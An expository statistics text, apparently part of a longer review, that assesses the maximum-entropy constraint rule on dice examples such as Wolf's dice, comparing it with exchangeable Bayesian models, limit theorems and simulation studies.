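The case for the rule is much stronger when $N$ is large. The sample average is then very likely to be close to the expectation under the die's long-run frequencies, and as long as the die doesn't change, those frequencies also apply to the next throw. So unless we have strong prior reasons to think otherwise, our expectation for the next throw should be close to the average.

Most defenders and critics can accept this argument, but it supports only approximate equality. The error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, whereas the constraint rule sets it to zero for every $N$.

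### Wolf's dice

Jaynes's best-known demonstration on real data used a very large sample. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times. *Wolf's Dice*, a blog post that takes the data from Jaynes, shows that the white die was clearly biased. A fair die should show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 53, but the white die showed a six 3,932 times. The post compares a fair die with one whose long-run frequencies could have been anything, using a flat prior over them. Wolf's counts are about 10⁵⁰ times more probable on the second hypothesis.

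Jaynes looked for physical causes of the bias and turned them into constraints. Makers hollow out the spots, which leaves the six side lighter than the one side opposite it, so high faces should come up more often. This shows up in the average number of spots, which was 3.598 for the white die. The second cause was the die's shape. A maker can easily cut two dimensions of a cube to match but may get the third slightly wrong. If the die is too long from the three to the four, those two faces will come up less often. Jaynes measured this with a quantity that equals 1 for a one, two, five or six and −2 for a three or four. Its expectation is zero for a fair die, and its average over Wolf's throws was 0.139.

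Maximising entropy with these constraints predicts the following counts:

| Face | Wolf's count | Fair die | Average spots only | Average spots and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| Two | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| Three | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| Four | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| Five | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| Six | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,852 |

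A common measure of misfit, chi-squared, adds up the squared gaps between the observed and predicted counts, after dividing each by the predicted count. It is 271 for the fair die, 199 with the first constraint and 9.4 with both. Two multipliers therefore account for nearly all of the bias. What remains is somewhat more than one would expect from chance, which would leave a chi-squared of 9.4 or more about one time in 40. (Jaynes at first allowed for more chance variation than this, on grounds that he later doubted.)

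Jaynes held that if the constraints include everything operating in an experiment, the observed frequencies will almost certainly be close to the predicted ones. If they are not, some physical influence must be missing from the constraints. With average spots as the only constraint, the prediction has far too many threes and fours, which suggests that something is wrong with the die along the axis through those two faces. After a second constraint is added for that axis, the two, the three and the six still came up more often than predicted. These faces meet at one corner, so a small chip there could explain the remaining discrepancy.

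Wolf's data also support Caticha's point about relevance. After 20,000 throws, the average number of spots is a very precise estimate of the expectation, but the prediction based on it alone is still poor. Jaynes succeeded because he thought about how people make dice and found a second quantity that mattered.

The fit is much weaker evidence for the constraint rule, because with so many throws almost any sensible rule gives nearly the same prediction. For instance, the Dirichlet prior with α = 1 puts the probability of a six within a thousandth of a percentage point of Wolf's observed frequency. Jaynes also judged the fit on the same throws that had supplied the averages, not on new ones.

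Suppose Wolf had stopped after 20 throws. If we take 3.598 as the die's true expectation, his sample average would typically have been off by about 0.39 spots. Someone who ignored the data and assumed a fair die would have been off by 0.10. By this measure, the sample average becomes more accurate than that assumption after about 320 throws.

### When the average is an improbable value

Shalizi also calls the idea of matching expectations to observations "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory". He thinks it seems plausible because people are used to distributions with a single sharp peak, where the expectation is close to the most probable value. In a distribution with two peaks, the expectation can fall between them, at a value that almost never occurs.

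His example is the random graph, a probability model for networks such as friendships. Researchers often fit an exponential family to a network by constraining features such as the number of links or triangles (groups of three people who all know one another). These models very commonly have two peaks, with the expectation in between.

For example, suppose that 2,001 networks are possible. A thousand have no triangles, one has five and a thousand have ten. A researcher observes one network, and it has five triangles. The constraint rule therefore sets the expected number of triangles to 5, and the maximum-entropy distribution with that expectation makes all 2,001 networks equally probable. Its expectation matches the observed count, but it gives that count a probability of only 1/2001, or about 0.05%.

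The objection is weaker when someone reports only the average number of triangles across many networks. The model does predict an average of 5, because about half the networks would have no triangles and half would have ten. But the objection is serious for a single network, which is often all that a researcher has.

Checking the fitted model against the data would reveal the problem. Shalizi credits Jaynes with testing his models, but adds that the procedures were inconsistent with Jaynes's Bayesian principles and do not rescue the general method. If the model fails the test, the researcher has to constrain a different quantity or abandon the family, because adjusting $\lambda$ can't help. In the made-up case, $\lambda$ is zero, and every other value makes a network with five triangles even less probable.

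## Is the answer about an old throw or a new one?

The arguments so far were about the next throw. A well-known argument for maximum entropy reaches the same formula by counting the sequences of throws that could have produced the reported average, but its conclusion is about a throw that went into that average.

Porta Mana calls this an old throw, and calls any throw outside the reported N a new throw. Porta Mana explained in 2017 that the contrast is "between unknown and partially known" outcomes, so the names don't depend on when the throws happened. If someone threw a die three times yesterday and reports the average of the first two, the third throw is new.

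Both kinds of question come up in practice. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its staff. The question of what a particular employee earns is about an old throw, because that salary is part of the average, while the question of what the next recruit will earn is about a new one.

### Two old throws that average 5

Suppose we are sure that the die is fair, so all 36 pairs of throws are equally probable. If we are told that two throws averaged 5, the only possible pairs are four-six, five-five and six-four. The first throw was therefore a four, a five or a six, with probability 1/3 each, and so was the second.

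Maximum entropy with the usual constraint rule gives the three impossible faces a combined probability of 13.1% and gives a six 47.8%. If we apply it to both old throws independently, each of the three possible pairs has a probability of about 6.5%, so the probability that the throws averaged 5 is only 19.5%, although we already know that they did. If a single throw averaged 5, it was certainly a five, but maximum entropy gives a five only 25.5%.

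A defender could reply that we left out a constraint. If an old throw cannot have been a one, a two or a three, we should set those probabilities to zero. Maximising entropy over the other three faces, with an expectation of 5, then gives each a probability of 1/3, which is correct. Porta Mana considers this reply but still prefers the ordinary probability calculation, because it shows which faces are impossible without anyone having to specify them.

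The repair also stops being exact when there are three throws instead of two. Ten sequences of three throws average 5, and the first throw is a six in four of them, a five in three, a four in two and a three in one. The exact probabilities are therefore 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but excluding the one and the two and maximising entropy gives 42.1%, 27.7%, 18.2% and 12.0%. The extra constraint doesn't apply to a new throw, because all six faces are still possible.

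### Counting the sequences

For old throws, the maximum-entropy answer improves quickly as N grows. To see why, consider six throws that average 5. There are 456 such sequences, but they are spread very unevenly over the possible combinations of faces. Only one consists entirely of fives, while 120 contain three sixes, a five, a four and a three, which is more than for any other combination. With ten times as many throws in the same proportions, the differences are enormous:

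| Shares of the faces | Entropy | Sequences of 6 throws | Sequences of 60 throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares of fours, fives and sixes | 1.099 | 90 | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Half sixes, the rest equal shares of threes, fours and fives | 1.242 | 120 | 6.6 × 10²⁹ |

The third combination has only a third more sequences than the second when there are six throws, but over a thousand times more when there are sixty.

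In general, if face $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of the $N$ throws, the number of possible sequences is

$$W(f) = \frac{N!}{\prod_i (N f_i)!} .$$

Siegel (2022), in *The principle of maximum entropy*, works out what happens to such counts for large $N$. The main tool is Stirling's approximation, $\ln n! \approx n \ln n - n$. Applying it to every factorial gives

$$\ln W(f) \approx N\ln N - N - \sum_i \big[N f_i \ln (N f_i) - N f_i\big] .$$

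Since the shares $f_i$ sum to one, most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\ln W(f) \approx -N\sum_i f_i \ln f_i = N H(f) .$$

The number of sequences therefore grows roughly like $e^{NH(f)}$. Porta Mana gives exact limits on the error, for $m$ possible outcomes:

$$\frac{e^{NH(f)}}{(N+1)^{m}} \le W(f) \le e^{NH(f)} .$$

Entropy here measures how many sequences share the same frequencies, and we maximise it to find the frequencies that can occur in the most ways. Porta Mana accepts this argument for frequencies but thinks it makes no sense for degrees of belief, since there is nothing comparable to count.

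### Jaynes's concentration theorem

A set of frequencies can have more sequences than any other set without having nearly all of them. To find out whether nearly all sequences have frequencies near the maximum, we need to compare the number that do with the number that don't.

Let $H^*$ be the greatest entropy of any distribution whose expectation equals the given average, and let $\delta > 0$ be a small gap. Among the sequences with that average, each set of frequencies whose entropy is at least $\delta$ below $H^*$ accounts for at most $e^{N(H^*-\delta)}$ sequences. There are at most $(N+1)^m$ such sets, because each of the $m$ faces can come up between 0 and $N$ times. The frequencies near the maximum account for about $e^{NH^*}$ sequences, apart from factors that grow or shrink much more slowly. The share of sequences in the low-entropy group is therefore roughly a power of $N$ times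 $e^{-N\delta}$. This share goes to zero as $N$ grows, however small the gap, because the exponential shrinks faster than the power of $N$ grows.

Jaynes called this the concentration of distributions at entropy maxima. He came across a more precise version by accident, while rechecking his calculations for Wolf's dice. He noticed that $N$ times the shortfall in entropy was always half the value of chi-squared. In the precise version, the quantity

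$$2N\big[H^* - H(f)\big]$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution across all the sequences that satisfy the constraints. For a die with one reported average, the distribution has four degrees of freedom, so 95% of the sequences have an entropy within about $4.74/N$ of the maximum. If 1,000 throws average 5, that is within 0.005. A typical sequence contains about 478 sixes, give or take 10.

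In *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, Vasicek (1980) proved a related result for independent throws of a die that may be loaded. Given the averages, the observed frequencies converge to those with the smallest relative entropy to the die's probabilities. For a fair die, these are the maximum-entropy frequencies.

### The conditional limit theorem

If sixes make up about 47.8% of the throws in nearly every possible sequence, and we have no information about the order, then there is about a 47.8% probability that a particular old throw, such as the first, was a six.

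Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved this more directly. They assume independent throws $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with equal probabilities for all faces. As $N$ grows, the probability that the first throw was $j$, given that the average was $a$, approaches the maximum-entropy value:

$$P\Big(x_1 = j \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n = a\Big) \;\to\; \frac{e^{\lambda j}}{Z(\lambda)} ,$$

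where $\lambda$ makes the expectation equal to $a$.

Their proof replaces the fair die with a loaded one. Suppose face $i$ has probability $p_i = e^{\lambda i}/Z(\lambda)$. A sequence of $N$ throws that totals $Na$ then has probability $e^{\lambda N a}/Z(\lambda)^N$, whatever its individual throws. All the sequences with that total are equally probable, just as they are for a fair die. So once we know the average, the probabilities for an old throw are the same whichever of the two dice produced it.

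We are therefore free to use the loaded die whose expectation is $a$, for which the reported average is no surprise. The definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(x_1 = j \mid \text{total} = Na) = p_j \times \frac{P(\text{the other } N-1 \text{ throws total } Na-j)}{P(\text{all } N \text{ throws total } Na)} .$$

When $N$ is large, the totals spread out over a wide bell curve, so a shift of a few spots hardly changes its height. The fraction is then close to 1, leaving $p_j$, the maximum-entropy probability.

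With two throws, the fraction is far from 1. If the first throw was a three, the second would have to be a seven, so the fraction is zero. For a six, the fraction is about 0.70, which brings 47.8% down to the correct 33.3%. Porta Mana's tables for a fair die that averaged 5 show how fast the difference disappears:

| Number of throws | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
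| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 27.6% | 45.0% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 14.4% | 26.6% | 46.4% |
| Very large | 2.1% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 25.5% | 47.8% |

With only six throws, the probability of each face is within three percentage points of its maximum-entropy value. Maximum entropy is therefore a good approximation for old throws of a die known to be fair, even when the sample is fairly small.

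The probabilities for an old throw differ slightly from the maximum-entropy ones even when the observed average is 3.5, the expected value for a fair die. Four throws can average 3.5 in 146 sequences. The first throw is a one in 21 of these and a three in 27, because three more throws can total 11 in more ways than they can total 13. An old throw was therefore a one with probability 14.4% and a three with probability 18.5%, whereas maximum entropy gives each a probability of 16.7%.

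### Exact and rounded averages

The theorem holds only if the possible values meet certain conditions. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of a quantity that can only be 0, π or 5. If the average is exactly π, every observation must have been π, because no sample that includes a 0 or a 5 can have that average. Maximum entropy would still give 0 and 5 some probability, however large the sample. This problem does not arise with a die, because the spots are whole numbers.

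Rounding matters more in practice. Suppose a very large number of throws of a fair die had an average between 4.5 and 5.5, which someone rounded to 5. Averages near 4.5 can occur in far more ways than averages near 5, so almost all the possible sequences have averages close to 4.5. Van Campenhout and Cover review a theorem by the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford, which implies that the probabilities for an old throw approach the maximum-entropy distribution with an expectation of 4.5. That distribution gives a six a probability of 34.7%. Treating the average as exactly 5 would give 47.8%.

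### Sanov's theorem

Behind these results is a more general one, Sanov's theorem, which gives the probability that a sample looks very different from its source. Let $r$ be the true probabilities of the outcomes and let $A$ be a set of possible frequencies, such as all those with an average of at least 5. Under mild conditions on $A$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\ln P(f \in A) \;\to\; -\min_{p \in A} D(p\|r) .$$

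The probability shrinks exponentially with the number of throws, at a rate that depends only on the member of $A$ with the smallest relative entropy to $r$. For a fair die and an average of at least 5, that member is the maximum-entropy distribution with an expectation of 5. Its relative entropy to the even distribution is ln 6 − 1.367, or about 0.424. In a long series, each additional throw therefore multiplies the probability of an average of at least 5 by about $e^{-0.424}$, or 0.65.

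Now suppose we know that the frequencies are in $A$. Every way this could have happened was improbable, but those close to the minimum are exponentially more probable than the rest, so they have almost all the probability once we condition on the report. *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) extends the analysis to general convex sets of distributions, meaning sets that contain every mixture of their members.

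Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, uses Sanov's theorem to explain the method's successes. If we draw many very large samples from an even distribution and keep only those with the required average, nearly all the samples we keep will have close to the maximum-entropy frequencies. Shalizi therefore sees maximising entropy as a shortcut for an exact probability calculation under special circumstances, not as a general law of inductive reasoning.

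Some problems in physics fit those circumstances. Van Campenhout and Cover point out that in 1922 Charles Galton Darwin and Ralph Fowler were already working out how a fixed total energy is distributed among many particles. A molecule in a gas whose total energy has been measured is like an old throw, because its own energy is part of that total. So is Shalizi's small system, which shares a fixed amount of energy with its environment.

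### A new throw of the same die

Under the same assumptions, the probability of a six on a new throw, one not included in the average, is 1/6. If the first two throws averaged 5, there are three possible pairs, and any of the six faces can follow each pair. This makes 18 equally probable sequences of three throws, and each face comes third in three of them.

The same is true for every $N$ and every possible average. If all sequences are equally probable, the throws are independent, so the old ones carry no information about the new one. Porta Mana says that such a model does not allow us to "learn from experience". After two million throws that averaged 5, the probability that an old throw was a six is 47.8%, but the probability that a new throw will be a six is still 16.7%. Anyone who accepts this model must regard the average of 5 as an extraordinary coincidence.

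This undermines the counting argument as a reason for using maximum entropy to predict new throws. The argument assumes that all sequences are equally probable, and under that assumption the correct prediction for a new throw is 1/6 for each face. Porta Mana notes that the most rigorous proofs, including Van Campenhout and Cover's, apply only to observations that contributed to the average.

The two questions are easy to confuse. Siegel starts with a die whose average roll is 4.5 and concludes that it must be weighted. Siegel then derives the distribution a fair die would be most likely to produce over many rolls if they averaged 4.5. This is the maximum-entropy distribution, which Siegel adopts as the weighted die's probabilities. But the calculation describes rolls that a fair die might have produced, and even after those rolls, a fair die would still have an equal chance of landing on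 each face on its next roll.

### Ignorance about the sequence

Assigning equal probabilities to all sequences of each length amounts to being certain that the die is fair. By de Finetti's theorem, the only prior over long-run frequencies that fits this assignment puts all its weight on the even distribution. This is true even if we chose equal probabilities because we knew nothing about the die and so had no reason to think one sequence more probable than another.

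The difference is large even for ten tosses of a coin. If all sequences are equally probable, ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024. With Laplace's flat prior over the long-run frequency of heads, the probability is

$$\int_0^1 q^{10}\,dq = \frac{1}{11} .$$

Laplace's prior makes repetitive sequences more probable than mixed ones, because a strongly biased coin might be producing them. That is also why the first ten tosses are evidence about the eleventh.

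The counting argument requires the old throws to be independent of one another, but in an exchangeable model they then provide no information about a new throw. Since order makes no difference in such a model, the first and second throws must be related in the same way as the first and the new one. If an old six makes a new six more probable, it must also make another old six more probable, and then the old sequences are not all equally probable.

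### What symmetry can't supply

The difference between the two questions is visible in the formulas for a general exchangeable model. Given the reported average $a$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{old} = k \mid a) = \sum_f f_k\, P(f \mid a), \qquad P(\text{new} = k \mid a) = \int q_k\, p(q \mid a)\, dq .$$

We average the share $f_k$ of face $k$ over the possible records if the throw is old, and the face's long-run frequency $q_k$ over the possible dice if it is new. Porta Mana's 2017 paper shows that the full expressions for the two cases differ only in that $q_k$ replaces $f_k$.

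If we knew the record's frequencies, symmetry would settle the first question. Picking an old throw would be like drawing a ball from an urn whose contents we know, so a record with 40% sixes would give a six a probability of 40%, whatever we believed about the die. Symmetry does not settle the second question in the same way, because the new throw is not one of the balls in the urn. To get from the record to the new throw, we need an opinion about how the two are connected, and in an exchangeable model the prior over long-run frequencies expresses that opinion. (The discussion in the 2017 paper appears to swap the two questions at this point, but its formulas agree with this account.)

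Porta Mana connects this with David Hume's problem of induction. De Finetti held that probability theory cannot justify our expectation that new cases will resemble old ones, and can only express that expectation in numbers and work out the consequences.

With a prior that allows learning, the answers for old and new throws converge as $N$ grows, because the frequencies in a long record are almost certainly close to the long-run frequencies. But they need not converge to the maximum-entropy distribution. With the Dirichlet prior and α = 1, for example, the probability that an old throw was a five is 50% after two throws averaging 5, not 33.3%. For a very large number of throws with the same average, Porta Mana's tables give a 54.3% probability that an old throw was a six, compared with 47.8% under maximum entropy.

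## What goes wrong with few observations?

The Dirichlet prior has the same effect as having already seen each face α times, and it lets us calculate exactly how far a sample average should move the expectation for a new throw.

### The weight of the sample average

If outcome $k$ has occurred $n_k$ times in $N$ observations, the Dirichlet prior gives it a probability of $(n_k + \alpha)/(N + m\alpha)$. To find the expectation of a quantity $f$, we multiply each probability by $f_k$ and add the results:

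$$E = \sum_k f_k\,\frac{n_k + \alpha}{N + m\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k n_k f_k + \alpha \sum_k f_k}{N + m\alpha} .$$

The first sum in the numerator is the total of all the observed values, or $N$ times the sample average $F$. The second is $m$ times the prior mean $\bar f$, the expectation when all outcomes are equally probable. Therefore

$$E = wF + (1-w)\bar f, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N + m\alpha} .$$

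The weight $w$ is the fraction of all throws, real and imaginary, that are real. The expectation depends on the counts only through $F$, so someone who has heard only the average has the same expectation as someone who saw every throw, although their probabilities for the individual faces may differ.

For two throws that averaged 5, with α = 1, the weight on the observed average is 2/8, or 1/4. The expectation is (1/4 × 5) + (3/4 × 3.5) = 3.875, which agrees with the longer calculation over possible records.

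The constraint rule sets $w$ to 1 for every $N$, which no positive α can do. Even a weight of 0.9 after two throws requires an α of about 0.037. That prior is odd because, before any throws, it gives an 85% probability that the second throw will match the first.

With more ordinary values of α, the average earns its weight slowly:

| Prior | 2 throws | 12 throws | 100 throws | 1,000 throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
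| α = 1 | 25% | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| α = 5 | 6% | 29% | 77% | 97% |
| α = 50 | 0.7% | 4% | 25% | 77% |
| Constraint rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We can also ask when the sample average alone is a better guide than the prior mean alone. Suppose that dice really do vary as the prior describes, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single throw of a fair die. Across such dice, the true expectation varies around 3.5 with variance $\sigma^2/(m\alpha+1)$. The average of $N$ throws misses the true expectation with a mean squared error of

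$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{m\alpha}{m\alpha+1} .$$

The two errors are equal when $N = m\alpha$, which is also where $w$ reaches one half. The sample average has the smaller error after 6 throws if α = 1 and after 300 if α = 50, which is close to the 320 that Wolf's white die would have needed. Before that point, ignoring the data would usually be better than using the constraint rule.

### Porta Mana's dice problems

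Porta Mana's 2009 study compares whole distributions, not only expectations. It covers fifteen problems in which the only information is the average of N throws of a die, where N is 1, 2, 6, 12 or very large and the average is 6, 5 or 3.5. For each problem, Porta Mana compares the maximum-entropy answer with those of three exchangeable models. The first puts all its probability on a fair die, and the second uses the Dirichlet prior. The third uses what Porta Mana later named the multinomial prior, which is roughly proportional to exp(L × entropy), so a larger L more strongly favours dice that are close to fair.

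The differences are greatest when every throw was a six. These are the probabilities of a six on a new throw:

| Method | 1 six | 2 sixes | 6 sixes | 12 sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 28.6% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| Dirichlet, α = 5 | 19.4% | 21.9% | 30.6% | 40.5% |
| Dirichlet, α = 50 | 16.9% | 17.2% | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Multinomial, L = 1 | 28.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 71.6% |
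| Multinomial, L = 50 | 18.3% | 19.8% | 24.8% | 30.7% |
| Certainly fair | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

With a very large number of sixes, every row except the last reaches 100%. Maximum entropy is there after one throw.

Maximum entropy also treats a single six very differently from a single five. After one six, it gives a six a probability of 100%. After one five, it gives a five only 25.5% and a six 47.8%, as it does whenever the average is 5. The evidence doesn't justify this difference, since each record shows one face once. The Dirichlet prior with α = 1 gives 28.6% to whichever face came up.

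One of the fifteen problems is impossible because a single throw of a die cannot average 3.5. The exchangeable models expose the mistake because they require dividing zero by zero. Maximum entropy ignores the number of throws, $N$, so it still assigns 1/6 to each face.

When the average is 3.5 and the data are possible, all the methods do well. Problems arise when the average is far from the middle, which often happens by chance in small samples. Porta Mana objects that, for six throws averaging 5, maximum entropy puts nearly three quarters of the probability on the five and the six. Porta Mana still finds the prediction for a new throw too concentrated on those faces when there are twelve throws.

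### Entropy above the "maximum"

These are the predictions for a new throw after twelve throws that averaged 5:

| Method | Expectation | Probability of a six | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 5.00 | 47.8% | 1.367 |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 4.50 | 37.7% | 1.605 |
| Dirichlet, α = 5 | 3.93 | 25.7% | 1.756 |
| Multinomial, L = 50 | 3.79 | 22.4% | 1.777 |

The maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest entropy of the four. Porta Mana calls this ironic, since people recommend the method as the one that commits them to the least.

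The Bayesian prediction can be more spread out than the maximum-entropy one without contradiction, because the latter has the greatest entropy only among distributions whose expectation is exactly 5, and the Bayesian predictions have different expectations. For two throws and α = 1, the Bayesian expectation is 3.875. The greatest possible entropy at that expectation is 1.768, and the Dirichlet prediction has 1.754. The difference in spread comes from the constraint rule, which fixes the expectation at 5, while the Bayesian prediction commits to less about it. Porta Mana's 2017 paper calls the rule "silly" when the sample is small compared with L.

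Small samples should usually leave us with more entropy, because having little data adds uncertainty to the randomness of the process itself. Isozaki (2018), in *A Thermodynamical Approach for Probability Estimation*, separates the two and argues that Jaynes's method does not correct for the uncertainty from having little data. In a Bayesian prediction, the two add up. For the coin that was either fair or biased 90% towards heads, the entropy of the prediction for the third toss is 0.492 after two heads. Of this, 0.412 is the average entropy of the two possible coins, weighted by their probabilities, and the remaining 0.081 (the figures are rounded) comes from not knowing which coin it is. Further tosses would shrink only the second part towards zero.

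### The cost of a zero

A forecaster who always gives each of six outcomes probability 1/6 has the highest entropy but never learns anything, so higher entropy alone does not make a forecast better. To compare forecasts, we need a score. A common one, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, 6.9 for 1/1000, and infinite for zero.

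If the true probabilities are $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one by the relative entropy $D(q\|p)$. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) points out that this measure penalizes forecasts that seriously underestimate true frequencies. The observed frequencies are generally a poor forecast by this measure because they are too sharp.

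After six sixes, maximum entropy gives the other five faces a probability of zero. If the die is fair, the penalty on the next throw is infinite with probability 5/6. The average penalty would be only 0.37 higher than the ideal forecast's under the Dirichlet prior with α = 1, and 0.02 higher under the multinomial prior with L = 50.

A probability of zero is also permanent under Bayes' theorem, because updating only multiplies it by another number. Fernandez-de-Cossio and Fernandez-de-Cossio Diaz (2015), in *Maximum entropy method*, give the example of a coin that lands heads on its first toss. The constraint rule then gives tails a probability of zero, and conditioning on later tosses could not change that, even after 10²⁰ tails. In practice the user would discard the old distribution and fit a new one to the new average.

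An average of 5 leads to no zeros, but the forecast can still be expensive. Suppose the die that averaged 5 over two throws is either fair or loaded exactly as maximum entropy predicts. The extra cost per throw is then:

| Forecast | If the die is fair | If it is loaded that way |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.52 | 0 |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Maximum entropy gives the better of these two forecasts only if the loaded die is at least 63% probable after the report. The report is 2.3 times as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one, so the forecaster would need to have given the loaded die a probability of at least about 42% before any throws, which is more than most people would give it.

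The average penalty for maximum entropy is infinite for every $N$, because a fair die can land on all sixes or all ones in any number of throws. With twelve throws the chance of this is about one in a billion, so the infinite average may reflect a flaw in logarithmic scoring as much as one in the constraint rule.

### More outcomes than observations

In *Maximum Entropy competes with Maximum Likelihood*, Allahverdyan and Martirosyan (2020) study a harder problem than a six-sided die, in which the sample is usually smaller than the number of possible outcomes. In their simulations, a quantity can take any whole value from 1 to 60. They draw 100 sets of true probabilities from a prior, generate 100 samples from each set, and measure the average relative entropy from the true probabilities to each estimate. They call an estimate "meaningless" if this average is higher than it is for the even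 distribution, which ignores the data.

They compare maximum entropy with the Bayesian prediction, which has the lowest possible average loss when its prior is the one that generated the probabilities. They also include regularised maximum likelihood, a simpler rule that adds the same small number $b$ to every count. This is the Dirichlet formula with $b$ in place of α. For each setting they find the best value of $b$.

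The table gives the average losses with 35 observations, where lower is better and maximum entropy uses only the sample average:

| How the true probabilities arise | Even distribution | Maximum entropy | Best regularised frequencies | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 2 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 1.798 | 1.723 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Probabilities tend to rise or fall with the value | 0.212 | 0.048 | 0.180 | 0.014 |

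In the first row, maximum entropy does worse than ignoring the data. The same was true for every α of 1 or more tested, as long as there were fewer observations than outcomes. This is because, under the weighting formula, the sample average becomes a better guide than the prior mean only when $N$ exceeds $m\alpha$, which is 120 for 60 outcomes and α = 2. If α is at least 1, $m\alpha$ is at least the number of outcomes, $m$, so a sample with fewer observations than outcomes is always too small.

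With α = 0.1, most of the probability falls on a few of the 60 values. The threshold $m\alpha$ is now only 6, and in the simulations maximum entropy predicts worse than the even distribution with 7 observations but better with 9. Its gain is still very small because it uses only the average. Unlike the regularised frequencies, the average doesn't show which values are common.

The third row shows the case where the method succeeds. The probabilities tend to increase with the value half of the time and decrease with it the other half. Someone who doesn't know which must start with an expectation of 30.5, but the true expectation is always near 20 or near 41, so a sample average is informative after very few observations. With 3 observations, maximum entropy is worse than the even distribution. From 5 observations onwards it beats the best regularised frequencies, and it still does with 241.

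Its advantage comes from the shape of the exponential family. Probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda z}$ can only rise or fall steadily as the value $z$ increases, and these true probabilities roughly do the same. When Allahverdyan and Martirosyan shuffled the numbers attached to the outcomes, the predictions became meaningless again, even with more observations than outcomes. A user who constrains the average is therefore making a substantive assumption about how probability relates to value, and the constraint helps only where that assumption is roughly true.

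The simulations also show that a poor prior can increase the loss more than the constraint rule does. In the third setting, a Bayesian who knows the average strength of the prior but not that the probabilities slope has a loss of 0.206 with 35 observations, which is hardly better than the loss from the even distribution and far worse than the loss from maximum entropy.

Adding the average square as a second constraint increases the loss in small samples. With α = 0.1 and 9 observations, the loss rises from 1.774 to 11.63. With 25 or more observations, the second constraint helps. In the third setting, it starts to help at about 45 observations.

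### Fitted models understate their entropy

Maximum entropy with the constraint rule also biases the fitted entropy downward. If we fitted a distribution to each of many samples from the same source, the average of their entropies would be lower than the entropy of the distribution fitted to the exact expectations.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Write $H^*(F)$ for the greatest entropy possible when the expectation is $F$. Its slope is $-\lambda$. Since the expectation changes with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance $\sigma^2$, the second derivative of $H^*$ is $-1/\sigma^2$. Now suppose the sample average is $F + \delta$, where $F$ is the true expectation. Then

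$$H^*(F+\delta) \approx H^*(F) - \lambda\delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

The error $\delta$ is zero on average, so its linear effect on the entropy cancels. The loss of entropy from the curvature is proportional to $\delta^2$, which averages $\sigma^2/N$, so the expected entropy is too low by about $1/(2N)$.

Macke, Murray and Latham (2013), in *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models*, derive the general result. With $c$ constraints, and if the true distribution belongs to the fitted family, the entropy is too low by about

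$$\frac{c}{2N} .$$

When a fair die is thrown twice and the average is the only constraint, the fitted distributions have an average entropy of 1.477 nats over all 36 possible pairs. That is 0.315 below the fair die's entropy of 1.792. The formula gives a gap of 0.25, so it is a reasonable guide even for two throws.

If we constrain every frequency, $c$ is $m-1$, because the last frequency follows from the others. The bias is then $(m-1)/(2N)$. This is an old result for observed frequencies, and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) uses it as background for its study of image generators.

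The formula matters most in neuroscience, where researchers fit maximum-entropy models to recordings of many neurons at once. In each short time window, a neuron either fires or stays silent. The usual model matches how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together, which takes 55 constraints for ten neurons and 5,050 for a hundred. The bias therefore grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the entropy grows only about in proportion to that number.

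Macke and colleagues roughly estimate that keeping the bias below 10% of the total entropy takes about 25 seconds of recording for a hundred neurons that each fire ten times a second. Measuring how much information the neurons carry about a stimulus is harder, because the experimenter has to repeat the stimulus about 2,500 times. For a ten-second stimulus, that takes nearly seven hours.

If the model is wrong, the bias can exceed the formula's value. It was up to about four times as large in simulated neurons with more complicated dependencies than the fitted model allowed. Such mismatches could become common, since *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) reports that models of single neurons and pairs were sufficient for about ten cells in the retina but systematically fail as populations grow. Adding constraints to fix the model increases $c$.

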